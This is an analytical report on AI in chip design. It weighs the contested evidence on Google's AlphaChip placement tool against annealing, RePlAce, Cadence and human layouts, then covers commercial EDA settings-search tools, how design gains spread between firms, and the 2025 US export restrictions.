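Google has documented the shorter wires but not how much of a TPU's performance comes from its layout. Shorter wires generally help with speed and power, and Google DeepMind describes the resulting chips as higher-performing. But the layout can't account for most of the performance. Google Cloud says Trillium trains large language models up to four times as fast as v5e, far more than a few percent less wire would be expected to achieve.

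The link from TPUs to AI models is well documented. Marini writes that Google trains its models on the newest TPUs, often with significant speedups. The article also describes a "continuous loop" at Google, though this is mostly AI researchers telling chip engineers what they need.

The link back to AlphaChip is the weakest. AlphaChip is a separate network from Gemini, so a better Gemini does not automatically make a better AlphaChip. Faster chips could help directly, since the AlphaChip team found in a follow-up study that training on more processors gave better placements. But the training for the *Nature* paper ran on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), not TPUs, so a better TPU would not have helped.

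Even if Google moved the training to TPUs, the gain would be small. On the very generous assumption that 6.2% less wire made the whole chip 6.2% faster, the 48 hours of pre-training would take about 45. Google would also wait a long time for the new chip. Google Cloud still listed Trillium as a preview product in November 2024, two years after tape-out.

The data loop could run faster because AlphaChip can practise on a circuit as soon as its netlist exists, long before a factory makes the chip. Such a loop could explain the rise in wire savings from 3.2% to 6.2%, but so could software improvements that engineers made in those two years. Google has not published a comparison that separates the two explanations.

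The data loop also does not clearly pass the deletion test. AlphaChip trains on circuits, which engineers design before any layout exists. If human experts had laid out every block of v5e, Google could still have used the v5e circuits to train AlphaChip for Trillium. AlphaChip may well improve as Google designs more chips, but the 3.2% saving on v5e did not produce the circuits needed for a later saving.

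## Whether AlphaChip beats older methods: the tests and the replies

In its published comparisons, Google tested AlphaChip against the company's engineers and RePlAce, mostly on TPU blocks that outsiders cannot obtain. Since 2022, several groups have compared AlphaChip with other methods, largely on public circuits, and it has usually lost. AlphaChip's creators reply that these groups ran it badly. The outcome matters for compounding because replacing a tool with an equally good one produces no gain to build on.

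### The dispute inside Google

By early 2022 Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, and several co-authors had drafted a paper called *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*. They argued that the method in the *Nature* paper had beaten only a weak version of simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s.

Annealing starts with a complete layout and changes it step by step, for instance by swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the proxy cost. It also keeps some changes that raise the cost, because a search that accepted only improvements would soon get stuck at a layout that no single change could improve, even if a much better one lay a few changes away. The usual rule accepts a rise of Δ in the cost with probability

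e^(−Δ/*T*)

where *T*, the temperature, starts high and slowly falls. At a temperature of 0.005, the program accepts a rise of 0.005 about 37% of the time. At 0.0005 it accepts the same rise about once in 22,000 tries. So it explores widely at first and settles down towards the end. AlphaChip has no such second thoughts. Once it has placed a macro, it can put it somewhere else only by starting a new attempt.

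Chatterjee's team gave annealing better starting layouts, two extra ways to change a layout, and the same computing time as AlphaChip. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) reports that annealing then usually found better layouts in less time. The tests covered 20 private TPU blocks and 17 public circuits dating from 2004. On the public circuits, AlphaChip's estimated wirelength was about 20% worse than that of older methods.

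A review committee at Google refused to let the team publish, saying the experiments did not support the conclusions. Goldie and colleagues write that they gave the committee short scripts, and that with these AlphaChip did much better than the draft reported and beat the improved annealing. So two groups with access to the same private blocks reached opposite results, and outsiders cannot repeat either experiment.

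Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. Chatterjee then sued, accusing Google of hyping its AI research to defraud shareholders and the public, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement by a Google investigator, who said Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to throw out the claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Google had already won dismissal of other claims. The ruling did not decide whether the accusations are true, and no trial, settlement or final judgment appears to have been reported since.

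### The first outside test

Google released much of its code in January 2022, but not the TPU blocks. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), rebuilt the missing parts and presented a comparison on public chip designs in March 2023. A commercial placer from Cadence did best, followed by annealing and then Google's method. On the Ariane processor, Google's method trained for about 32 hours, annealing ran for 12.5 hours, and Cadence's placer took three minutes.

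Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, added the UCSD results to a long-running comparison of academic tools on 18 chips. On average, Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce, and annealing used 17% more, according to Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*. The magazine asked Google for its own benchmark results but received none.

Goldie and colleagues answered the UCSD study in detail in 2024. Their main objection is that Cheng and Kahng's group at UCSD trained AlphaChip from scratch on each circuit, which they compare to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it has ever seen a game of Go. The UCSD group had followed Google's own instructions, which described from-scratch training because Google could not yet share a pre-trained network. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code had always allowed users to pre-train the network themselves.

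They also object that the UCSD group used less computing power than the *Nature* paper. AlphaChip learns from the attempts of many parallel programs, called collection jobs, to place macros. The UCSD group used 26 of these jobs and eight GPUs, compared with 512 jobs and 16 GPUs for the *Nature* paper. They argue that the group also stopped training early. Of the four circuits with published training curves, two were still improving at the end and two had gone wrong partway through.

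A third complaint is that the UCSD circuits used older manufacturing processes, at 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's blocks used 7 nanometres or less. At the smaller sizes, factories usually have to print a single layer in several passes, and space for wires runs out sooner. A proxy cost tuned for Google's processes might therefore need different weights on older ones.

Google also ran its own comparison with commercial tools. In May 2020 the engineers responsible for 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final chip metrics, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat another on 15, lost on one and tied on four. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, because the judges didn't know which method had made which layout. But Google published neither the layouts nor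 the margins, and says its software licences prevent it from naming the tools.

### Markov's case against the paper

Markov's article combines the findings of the internal draft and the UCSD study. It contains no new experiments, but explains why AlphaChip might perform worse than older methods. AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a coarse grid, whereas analytical programs such as RePlAce move many components at once and can put them anywhere. The *Nature* team also ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its designers intended it for the full circuit.

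Markov also doubts the timing results in the *Nature* paper. The proxy cost contains no measure of timing, and timing varies a great deal from one run to the next. In the UCSD data, the standard deviation of AlphaChip's total delay was more than half the average, so a difference on a single block means little. (Luck is a less convincing explanation for AlphaChip's lower worst delay on all five *Nature* blocks. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen once in 32 times. Trying many layouts and reporting the best could still produce it.)

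Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on TPU blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, as a form of "dogfooding" (using its own product even when a better one exists). Goldie and colleagues call the idea absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project.

They also point out that Markov co-wrote the internal draft and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that the article disclosed neither. Both facts are good reasons to check Markov's claims against someone else's data. The UCSD researchers also have an interest, since Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, but the group released its circuits, scripts and results for others to examine.

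### The second UCSD test

Cheng and colleagues designed their updated study around Google's objections. The 2025 version compares AlphaChip with annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's placer and human experts.

They fine-tuned Google's pre-trained checkpoint and also trained AlphaChip from scratch. They raised the number of collection jobs from 26 to 256 and doubled training from 200 iterations to 400, where an iteration is one round of making attempts and adjusting the network. If training failed on a large circuit, they ran it again up to twice. They kept the eight GPUs because AlphaChip's developers had recommended an eight-GPU setup in a 2022 paper. That paper also indicated that extra collection jobs speed up training without improving the result.

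A good check on whether they ran AlphaChip properly is Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane, the only one of its test circuits that Google has made public. Their proxy cost on this circuit was 0.761 with the checkpoint and 0.772 from scratch. Lower is better, and the best result in Google's repository works out at 0.787. Too little computing power is therefore an unlikely explanation for AlphaChip's losses on this circuit.

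The researchers also strengthened annealing. Their program works on 80 layouts at once. Half start with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the chip, and half with them packed together from one corner. Nine times during a run, the program picks the eight layouts with the lowest proxy cost and replaces the other 72 with copies of them. It then changes each copy independently. This method, called "go with the winners", dates from 1994. It lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with the annealing in the 2023 study, using a quarter of the processor threads.

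The main circuits were Ariane (133 macros), a four-core version of the BlackParrot processor (220) and MemPool Group, a cluster of small processors (324). Cheng and colleagues laid out each one for 45-, 12- and 7-nanometre processes, nine cases in all. They ran every layout through Cadence's design software until the wires were in place, so they measured the routed design and not just a proxy for it.

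The table shows the 7-nanometre results, with the wirelength in metres first and the total delay in nanoseconds second. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 1.01 / 105 | 8.88 / 1,449 | 27.2 / 629 |
| Annealing | 0.89 / 141 | 7.27 / 425 | 26.9 / 941 |
| RePlAce | 0.92 / 124 | 6.72 / 590 | 26.2 / 820 |
| Cadence | 0.84 / 146 | 6.10 / 240 | 23.3 / 225 |
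| Human | 1.18 / 82 | 6.52 / 357 | 24.6 / 193 |

(The AlphaChip results for Ariane and BlackParrot come from Google's checkpoint. On MemPool, either the checkpoint version or the from-scratch version failed to learn, and the table gives the result of the one that succeeded.)

AlphaChip needed 20% more wire than Cadence's placer on Ariane, 45% more on BlackParrot and 17% more on MemPool. Power use differed much less. Cadence's layout used about 4% less power than AlphaChip's on MemPool, and all the methods were within about 1% of each other on Ariane.

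AlphaChip did better on timing. It had the lowest total delay of any program on Ariane, and it beat annealing on this measure in more than half of the nine cases. But Markov's point about noise applies here too. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, averaging 160. Ten annealing runs ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds, averaging 94. The table uses the worst of those ten runs, so it probably makes annealing look worse on Ariane than it is. Wirelength hardly varied between runs, so the difference in wirelength is much more reliable.

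Annealing produced shorter wires than the checkpoint version in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires of any method in eight of the nine. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat AlphaChip on the chip-quality measures in five of six cases, and no expert spent more than 12 hours on a design.

AlphaChip also used far more computing time. Cheng and colleagues put fine-tuning on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot at about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each GPU as ten processors. Annealing took about 900 processor-hours, Cadence's placer 2.6 and RePlAce 0.3. The AlphaChip figure excludes the pre-training Google had already done.

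Goldie and colleagues had complained that the 2023 study compared their 2020 method with newer commercial software, so the update includes older versions of Cadence's placer. On the 7-nanometre Ariane design, the 2019 version produced a layout with 13% less wire than AlphaChip did with its 2024 checkpoint, but with somewhat more total delay.

### Pre-training, initial placement and private blocks

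The update supports Google on one point. The 2023 study found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter when the program that groups the cells was given an initial placement from a commercial tool. In the update's test on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the layout made without an initial placement had slightly shorter wires. This agrees with Google's own test on a TPU block.

Pre-training gave mixed results. The researchers built larger circuits by joining two or four copies of Google's Ariane. Starting from scratch, AlphaChip could not learn to place the largest circuit, which had 532 macros, but it succeeded when it started from Google's checkpoint. That run took 189 hours, while annealing took ten hours and produced a layout with an estimated 12% less wire. On ordinary Ariane, the pre-trained network took about as long as the untrained one to reach a good layout, whereas Google had reported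 that pre-training made this much faster.

Cheng and colleagues also tried pre-training AlphaChip on altered copies of MemPool. Training succeeded with three or four variants and failed with five or seven. This is weak evidence against the idea that the tool gets better with every chip it sees, because the variants were flipped or shifted versions of a single circuit and the runs were short. Google successfully pre-trained on 20 different blocks, and its checkpoint gave better layouts than the ones Cheng and colleagues trained.

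The study could not include Google's private TPU blocks, where Google says AlphaChip beats other methods. AlphaChip might do better on them because it was trained on TPU blocks. They may also be less tightly packed than most commercial designs, which Markov infers from the peer-review file and from Google engineers' advice. A program can perform well on one company's circuits and poorly on others, so Google's blind comparison and the UCSD results could both be right.

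The published study also leaves out AlphaChip's combination with DREAMPlace, an analytical program that places the cells after AlphaChip has placed the macros. Google now recommends DREAMPlace over the force-directed method in the original paper. The UCSD group tested the combination on three designs at one reviewer's request, but the reviewers later advised leaving the results out of the article, so the group put them online. The journal comparison is therefore a better test of the *Nature* paper's claims than of what Google would use today.

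A separate software team at Google replicated the *Nature* results before the code came out. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful replication outside Google.

### When a better score doesn't give a better chip

AlphaChip and annealing both try to lower the proxy cost. To find out how much this helps the finished chip, Cheng and colleagues took 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for Ariane and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking on each final measure. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total delay. So for any two of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but a smaller total delay only about 55% of the time.

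Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the 2023 study, partly because it left out layouts with high proxy costs. Bad layouts are easy to tell from good ones, so including them would probably raise the correlation. But a designer choosing between good layouts needs the proxy cost to rank those layouts accurately.

The weak correlation could limit feedback. A faster TPU might let AlphaChip train for longer and reach a lower proxy cost, but if a lower proxy cost barely improves timing, the extra computing power would do little to make chips faster. Markov similarly predicts that neither AlphaChip nor annealing would produce much better chips with more computing power.

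The same problem affects other programs. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) introduced ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits for testing placement programs by the final PPA. They tested six programs, not including AlphaChip, and found the final results unsatisfactory. The next table gives average macro-placement results from the first version of the benchmark (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024). Each figure is a change from the standard placer in OpenROAD, a free set of chip-design tools, so a minus sign means an improvement.

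| Program | Estimated macro wiring | Final wirelength | Power | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA (evolutionary search) | −35% | +10% | +1.5% | −0.5% |
| Simulated annealing | −16% | +10% | +6% | +31% |
| DREAMPlace (analytical) | −14% | +6% | +1.5% | +2.5% |
| AutoDMP (DREAMPlace with automatic tuning) | −30% | −5% | +1% | +54% |
| MaskPlace (reinforcement learning) | +68% | +15% | +5% | −2% |
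| ChiPFormer (reinforcement learning) | −32% | +2% | +1.5% | +36% |

Five of the six methods reduced the estimated wiring between macros, but only AutoDMP shortened the wires on the finished layout, and its total delay was by far the worst. MaskPlace had the worst wiring estimate but the best total delay. Layouts from all six used more power than the standard placer's.

The list of "AI" programs includes annealing, an older method that did badly, so the results don't show that older methods beat AI. The macro results also come from few circuits, since only eight of the 20 in the first version contain macros. Still, they suggest that the target a program optimizes matters more than whether it learns.

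*See it to Place it* (2026), which uses vision-language models to guide placement, defends the use of wirelength on the grounds that longer wires have more resistance and capacitance and so add delay and power. That is true of any one wire, but a chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, and a layout whose wires are short on average can still have a few long ones on that path.

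A learned system can do better when trained on a better target. *PPAPlace* (2026) trains a network to predict final chip quality from layouts whose approximate wire routes are already known, then uses the predictions to adjust the macros. On five ChiPBench circuits kept out of training, it reduced the worst delay by an average of 22% and the total delay by 51% compared with the benchmark's standard placer, without increasing power use. Routing the training examples takes far more computation than estimating wirelength. If the extra computation reliably produces better chips, a tool of this kind would benefit more from added computing power than AlphaChip does.

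### What the journals did

*Nature* added a note to the AlphaChip paper in September 2023, telling readers that the performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. At about the same time, Kahng retracted the commentary that had accompanied the paper in 2021, which had called for others to replicate the results. His view changed after more information about Google's methods became public.

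A year later *Nature* removed the note and published the authors' addendum. Goldie and colleagues say that the journal put the paper through a second peer review and that an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". The paper has not been retracted, but the commentary on it remains retracted.

Markov's critique came under investigation too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes *Communications of the ACM*, placed an expression of concern above the article, saying it was investigating the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures. In December 2024 the magazine's editor-in-chief, James Larus, invited AlphaChip's creators to submit a technical response for peer review.

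None of these decisions is a comparison of chip layouts. *Nature*'s decision to keep the paper doesn't show that AlphaChip beats Cadence's placer, and if Markov failed to disclose a job at Synopsys, that would not change the UCSD measurements.

### Useful, better, or more computing power

People arguing about AlphaChip often conflate three questions: whether it is useful in production, whether it beats the best alternative, and whether it adds computing power that would not otherwise exist.

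AlphaChip is almost certainly useful to Google, which has kept using it on TPUs. But engineers may keep using a tool because it is convenient and good enough, so its continued use doesn't show that it beats older methods.

On public circuits, AlphaChip does not beat the best alternative. The second UCSD test addressed most of Google's objections, and Cadence's placer still produced shorter wires in a tiny fraction of the time. On TPU blocks, Google's blind comparison favored AlphaChip, but outsiders can't check it. Google could do much to settle the question by publishing its own results on the UCSD circuits.

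Only the third question bears on compounding. Answering it requires comparing the TPU that Google built with the one it would have built without AlphaChip, when it would have placed the macros using its engineers, a commercial placer, annealing or some mixture of them. If AlphaChip makes a chip 3% faster than a human layout would, and the next-best tool would have made it 2% faster, AlphaChip has added only about 1%. If the next-best tool would have done equally well, the first gain *g* is zero, and so is the total gain *g*/(1 − *k*), however strong the feedback.

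Even if AlphaChip were worse than other placers on average, it could still improve a chip by winning on a few blocks, because a company can run several placers on every block and keep the best layout. In Google's blind comparison, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 of 20 blocks. If that result is right, adding AlphaChip to that tool would have improved those 13 blocks, but without knowing the margins, nobody outside Google can tell whether the TPU became 2% better or 0.02%.

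Whether AlphaChip saves time also depends on what it is compared with. It is weeks faster than the human process Google described in 2020, but no faster than Cadence's placer, which took between two minutes and two hours on the UCSD circuits.

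## Commercial chip-optimization tools and how design leads spread

AlphaChip does the job of a layout program, while the best-known commercial AI tools search for better settings for existing layout programs. Synopsys launched the first of these tools, DSO.ai (for "design space optimization"), in 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. According to Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design* (2023), three Synopsys engineers began work on the idea after the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016.

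### Searching over settings

An EDA program has many settings, which control choices such as how tightly it packs the cells and how it builds the clock network. *CROP* (2025), a paper on tuning these settings with language models, notes that different settings often give drastically different PPA on a large modern design. Engineers have traditionally found good settings through experience and a lot of trial and error.

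Suppose an engineer can change three settings. *ORFS-agent* (2025), a research system built on the free OpenROAD tools, tunes these settings among others, but the results below are invented. The first setting flattens the design's hierarchy, so that the synthesis program can optimize across module boundaries. The second turns on an extra round of small placement adjustments. The third is the width of the groups into which the program gathers components that share a clock signal, and the engineer allows 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations. The score is the power in milliwatts plus 0.1 for every picosecond by which the slowest signal is late, so lower is better.

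| Trial | Flatten | Extra round | Group width | Power (mW) | Lateness (ps) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | no | no | 100 | 30.0 | 20 | 32.0 |
| 2 | yes | no | 100 | 29.5 | 10 | 30.5 |
| 3 | no | yes | 100 | 29.6 | 22 | 31.8 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 100 | 29.0 | 12 | 30.2 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 80 | 29.8 | 4 | 30.2 |
| 6 | yes | yes | 90 | 29.2 | 5 | 29.7 |

Trials 2 and 3 show that flattening helps a lot and the extra round helps a little, so trial 4 uses both. The last two trials vary the group width. Narrower groups make the signals less late but use more power, and a width of 90 is the best compromise so far. The search has improved the score from 32.0 to 29.7 in six runs, without changing how the program places a cell or routes a wire.

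Twenty combinations are few enough to try all of them. Twelve settings with five values each would give about 244 million, which would take nearly 15,000 years at 45 runs a day, so the program has to use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. One common method, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts a score for each untried combination and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and the program uses both to pick the next trial.

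Synopsys's head of AI, Andersen, said in a 2022 talk, *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Optimization for Superior Performance, Power and Productivity in Chip Design*, that DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning. It changes the settings, the design tools produce a layout, and the layout's power, performance and area (PPA) determine the reward. The engineer then gets a range of designs, each the best found for a particular trade-off, such as between power and speed.

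A settings search can use the results of the real design tools instead of a proxy cost like AlphaChip's, because it needs a hundred or so trials rather than hundreds of thousands.

### What the customers gained, and compared with what

The clearest published example comes from *Use of AI/ML in Electronic Design Automation and Engineering Simulation* (Banerjee, 2026), a Synopsys talk at a chip-layout conference. With Synopsys's standard settings, a data-centre processor core made on a 5-nanometre process ran at 1.75 GHz and drew 29.8 milliwatts. After 90 runs over two days, with no human involvement, DSO.ai found settings that gave 1.95 GHz at 27.9 milliwatts.

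That is 11% faster with 6% less power, a much larger gain than AlphaChip's typical savings. But the baseline is the standard settings, which a chip company would normally tune before sending a design to the factory, so engineers would have found some of the 11% anyway.

The table lists this result with others from Banerjee, Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, a Synopsys press release (2026) and a blog post, *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*.

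| User | Tool | Reported gain | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys (test core) | DSO.ai | 11% faster, 6% less power | standard settings | Banerjee |
| Unnamed | DSO.ai | 30% less leakage | months of manual tuning | Banerjee |
| STMicroelectronics, SK hynix and others | DSO.ai | up to 25% less power, productivity more than tripled | not stated | Tom's Hardware |
| MediaTek | Cerebrus | 5% less area, 6% less power | not stated | *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* |
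| AMD | several Synopsys AI tools | 50% less time to final checks | not stated | Synopsys |

Only the leakage result is compared with the right baseline, the best result experts had achieved by hand. Leakage is the power transistors waste when not switching, so a 30% cut in leakage is a smaller cut in total power. "Up to 25%" is the best result among several customers, so it gives little idea of the typical result.

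The AMD figures are also hard to interpret. Synopsys reports that productivity roughly doubled and that overall design costs fell by a factor of five. Doubling productivity would halve the cost of the engineers' time, so either most of the fivefold saving came from somewhere else or the two figures cover different work.

SemiWiki reports that Samsung has used DSO.ai on its Exynos phone chips. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* credits DSO.ai with 12% more performance, 25% less power and 5% less area on Samsung's 2-nanometre process. But Samsung had given the same three numbers in 2023 for the move from its 3-nanometre process to its 2-nanometre one. The gains most likely come from the new process, and DSO.ai's share of them is unknown.

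Vendors or their customers reported all the gains in the table. There is independent evidence for the general method, but not for the two products. *ORFS-agent* tunes either four or 12 settings and compares the results with OpenROAD's defaults. The system in the more recent *Phase-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search with LLM-Guided Proposal for Multi-Objective Physical Design* (2026) found settings that improved one of the PPA measures over the defaults without worsening the others. So automatic search clearly beats no tuning, but there is much less independent evidence on how far it beats a good engineer.

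Adoption is indirect evidence that the products are useful. Synopsys' *Boosting Chip Design & Verification with AI EDA Tools* reports that DSO.ai has passed 100 production tape-outs, and Cadence put Cerebrus at more than 1,000 by early 2025. Customers also pay for them; *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a survey of the industry's finances, reports that contracts with AI-enhanced tools bring in about 20% more at renewal.

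This is weaker evidence than it looks, because large customers buy dozens of tools in one bundle for one annual payment. Kundojjala and colleagues argue that a customer therefore can't work out the return on any single tool. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* suggests that for many users the result is simply no worse than manual tuning, though even that would save engineers a lot of time.

### Why reinforcement learning works better outside the algorithms

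Andersen, whose company sells DSO.ai, reportedly said in 2026 that reinforcement learning inside core EDA algorithms had not worked out. DSO.ai works outside those algorithms. Groeneveld makes the same distinction in *From Hard-Coded Heuristics to ML-Driven Optimization*, between machine learning "inside" and "outside" the loop of design steps.

A placement program has to position millions of cells in a circuit it has not processed before. It can use formulas to calculate how moving a cell changes the estimated wirelength, which a learned policy would have to discover by trial and error. But no formula predicts how a chip's power will change when an engineer changes six settings together. Testing each combination also takes hours, so a program that picks settings slightly better than an engineer can save days. AlphaChip's losses to Cadence's placer on public circuits fit this explanation.

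The remark is also about reinforcement learning, not machine learning in general. In the 2022 talk, Andersen listed several prediction models already used in Synopsys's tools. One predicts which signal paths will limit the chip's speed, which makes optimization twice as fast. Another sorts violations of the factory's rules by type, which cuts the time needed to fix them to between a half and a third. These models guide a conventional algorithm rather than replace it.

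### Does the search feed itself?

Faster computers let a chip-optimization tool run more trials in its search for good settings, but extra trials soon stop helping much. Suppose the tool picked settings at random, and the speed of the resulting chips followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of 90 trials would be about 4.9% faster than the average trial, and the best of 180 about 5.4% faster, so doubling the computing power would add only half a percentage point.

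If the search made the next computer 10% faster, that computer could run 99 trials instead of 90, and the best result would improve by about 0.07 percentage points. The return per cycle, *k*, would then be 0.007, so a first gain of 10% would grow to 10.07%. A search that learns is more efficient than random guessing, but it also finds the easy improvements first.

A better AI chip might not let electronic design automation (EDA) programs run more trials, since they have mostly run on ordinary processors. This may change. ABI Research reports that NVIDIA invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025 as part of a partnership to use GPUs to speed up engineering and design work.

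The results of old trials could matter more. Andersen reported that DSO.ai beat the experts' best leakage result when it started from scratch, then beat its own record when it started with what it had learned before. *CROP* cites several earlier studies in which tuning results carried over between similar designs. Banerjee gives another possible example. When Synopsys moved its 5-nanometre processor core to a 4-nanometre process, DSO.ai beat the standard settings by 16% on speed, while using 3.5% more power, after only 15 runs. The tool may have reused results from the earlier search, or the new target may just have been easier.

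This data loop passes the deletion test more clearly than AlphaChip's does. The record of which settings worked exists only because someone ran the earlier search, whereas AlphaChip trains on circuits that engineers would have designed anyway. It is unclear how strong the loop is, because Andersen's slides give no figure for the gain from prior learning, and both runs had the same goal and the same kinds of settings. Good settings for one processor core are less useful for a very different chip, or after the vendor has rewritten the placement program.

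### One vendor, many rivals

Even a strong loop would give a chipmaker no lead if its rivals had the same tool. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold more than 85% of the market for electronic design automation (EDA) software, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, and their customers include NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Customers used to buy a version of the software and could put off upgrading. Most now pay an annual fee that includes updates, so they run the latest version.

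Suppose a new release of a placement tool makes chips 4% faster, and NVIDIA and AMD get it at about the same time. If NVIDIA is just starting a design and AMD is about to tape one out, only NVIDIA's next chip will have the speedup. A design cycle later, both companies' chips will have it, so neither chipmaker will be ahead and every AI developer who buys the chips will benefit. This spread of a technique or its benefits from the first holder to rivals is called diffusion. In electronic design automation (EDA), it happens through sales contracts that give rival chipmakers the same releases.

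AI assistance may already be standard in chip design. Cadence cites an analyst's estimate that more than half of advanced chip designs now use it. "Advanced" here means 28 nanometres and below, which includes processes well over a decade old, so the estimate doesn't give the share among leading AI chips. Design-tool vendors are now adding language models and agents to their products. Synopsys (2026), for example, announced a partnership with OpenAI in September.

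AI design methods can also spread from chipmakers to vendors. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) says that DSO.ai followed many internal efforts by chip designers to use AI in the same way. A company that builds such a tool for itself may have a few years' lead before a vendor sells something similar to everyone.

### What stays inside a company

A company's design data spreads much less easily than the software used to design chips. Two rivals may both license DSO.ai, but the one with twenty finished chips has a far larger record of what worked. It has little reason to share that record, which would also reveal a good deal about its chips. Google similarly released AlphaChip's code but kept its TPU blocks private.

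Experience also tends to stay within a firm. An engineer has to decide which settings are worth searching, what to aim for and when a result looks wrong. Kundojjala and colleagues count more than 8,000 chip designers at Apple, and a newcomer with the same software licences can't match them quickly. But companies can buy some of this experience from Broadcom, Marvell and other design houses, which turn customers' architectures into finished chips and use what they learn from one project on the next.

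Chipmakers also build tools that they keep in-house, and NVIDIA has two well-known ones. One of them, PrefixRL, designs adders and similar small circuits. When a computer adds two 64-bit numbers, a carry from the lowest digit can affect the highest, just as in adding 1 to 9,999. Working through the digits in order is slow, so fast adders compute many carries at once, and the logic for this can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. PrefixRL's network changes one arrangement into another and receives a reward based on the area and delay that a synthesis program measures for each result. At equal delay, *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) reports adders up to 16.0% smaller than existing designs for 32-bit numbers and up to 30.2% smaller for 64-bit numbers. Some also beat the adders from a commercial tool.

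PrefixRL, which uses reinforcement learning to design the circuit itself, looks like an exception to Andersen's verdict, but it was applied to adders, which are small and can each be reused thousands of times on a chip. NVIDIA can justify a long training run for a single adder, whereas a placement program has to handle a new circuit every time. The saving on the whole chip is also far below 30%. If such circuits took up 2% of the silicon, making all of them 30% smaller would free 0.6% of it.

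NVCell works one level down, on the layout inside each standard cell. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told Communications of the ACM that this work used to take a team of 8 to 10 people weeks or months, and now takes one night on a single GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore help design their successors, but this feedback loop is weak because nearly all of the time saving came with the first version. A GPU twice as fast would finish the job earlier in the night, but the engineers still wouldn't use the result until morning.

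NVIDIA also published the PrefixRL method, so rivals can build their own version without seeing the code, which probably keeps NVIDIA's lead from these tools modest.

### The 2025 export restrictions

Vendors can spread chip-design tools only where governments allow the sale. In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed a licence to supply EDA software to customers in China. Synopsys stopped its sales and support there. In early July, the department withdrew the requirement as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports.

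The episode showed that one government could interrupt a country's access to the leading tools by sending a few letters. Siemens is German, but its EDA business is largely American and had to comply too. The annual licences that spread improvements quickly also make customers easier to cut off. As Kundojjala and colleagues explain, a customer that stops paying loses access, while under the old contracts it could have kept running an old version for years.

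The restrictions did not last long enough to show what a permanent cut-off would do, because chip projects take years and a company in the middle of one can work for a while with the software it has already installed. The quick reversal also showed the limits of this power, since China had something the United States wanted in return and the vendors stood to lose a large market. A country that has been cut off once has a strong reason to build its own tools.

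Chinese companies had been developing their own chip-design tools since before 2025, partly because the United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019. By November 2026, Huawei had linked tools from several Chinese suppliers into a chain and tested it on a chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). One supplier, Phlexing, makes software that calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires and checks the power supply. Its chairman called the chain the industry's first successful integration of domestic tools. This is an advance because one missing tool can stop a project, but chips designed with a working chain can still be slower than those designed with American tools.

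Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, is acquiring other companies to fill gaps in its digital design tools. It plans to pay about $33 million for control of Easy-Logic, which makes software for optimizing digital logic (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*). Its recent deals also cover verification, placement and routing (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). These are central parts of digital chip design, so Empyrean's gaps there leave it well behind Synopsys and Cadence. Analysts quoted in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) caution that breaking American dominance will be difficult.

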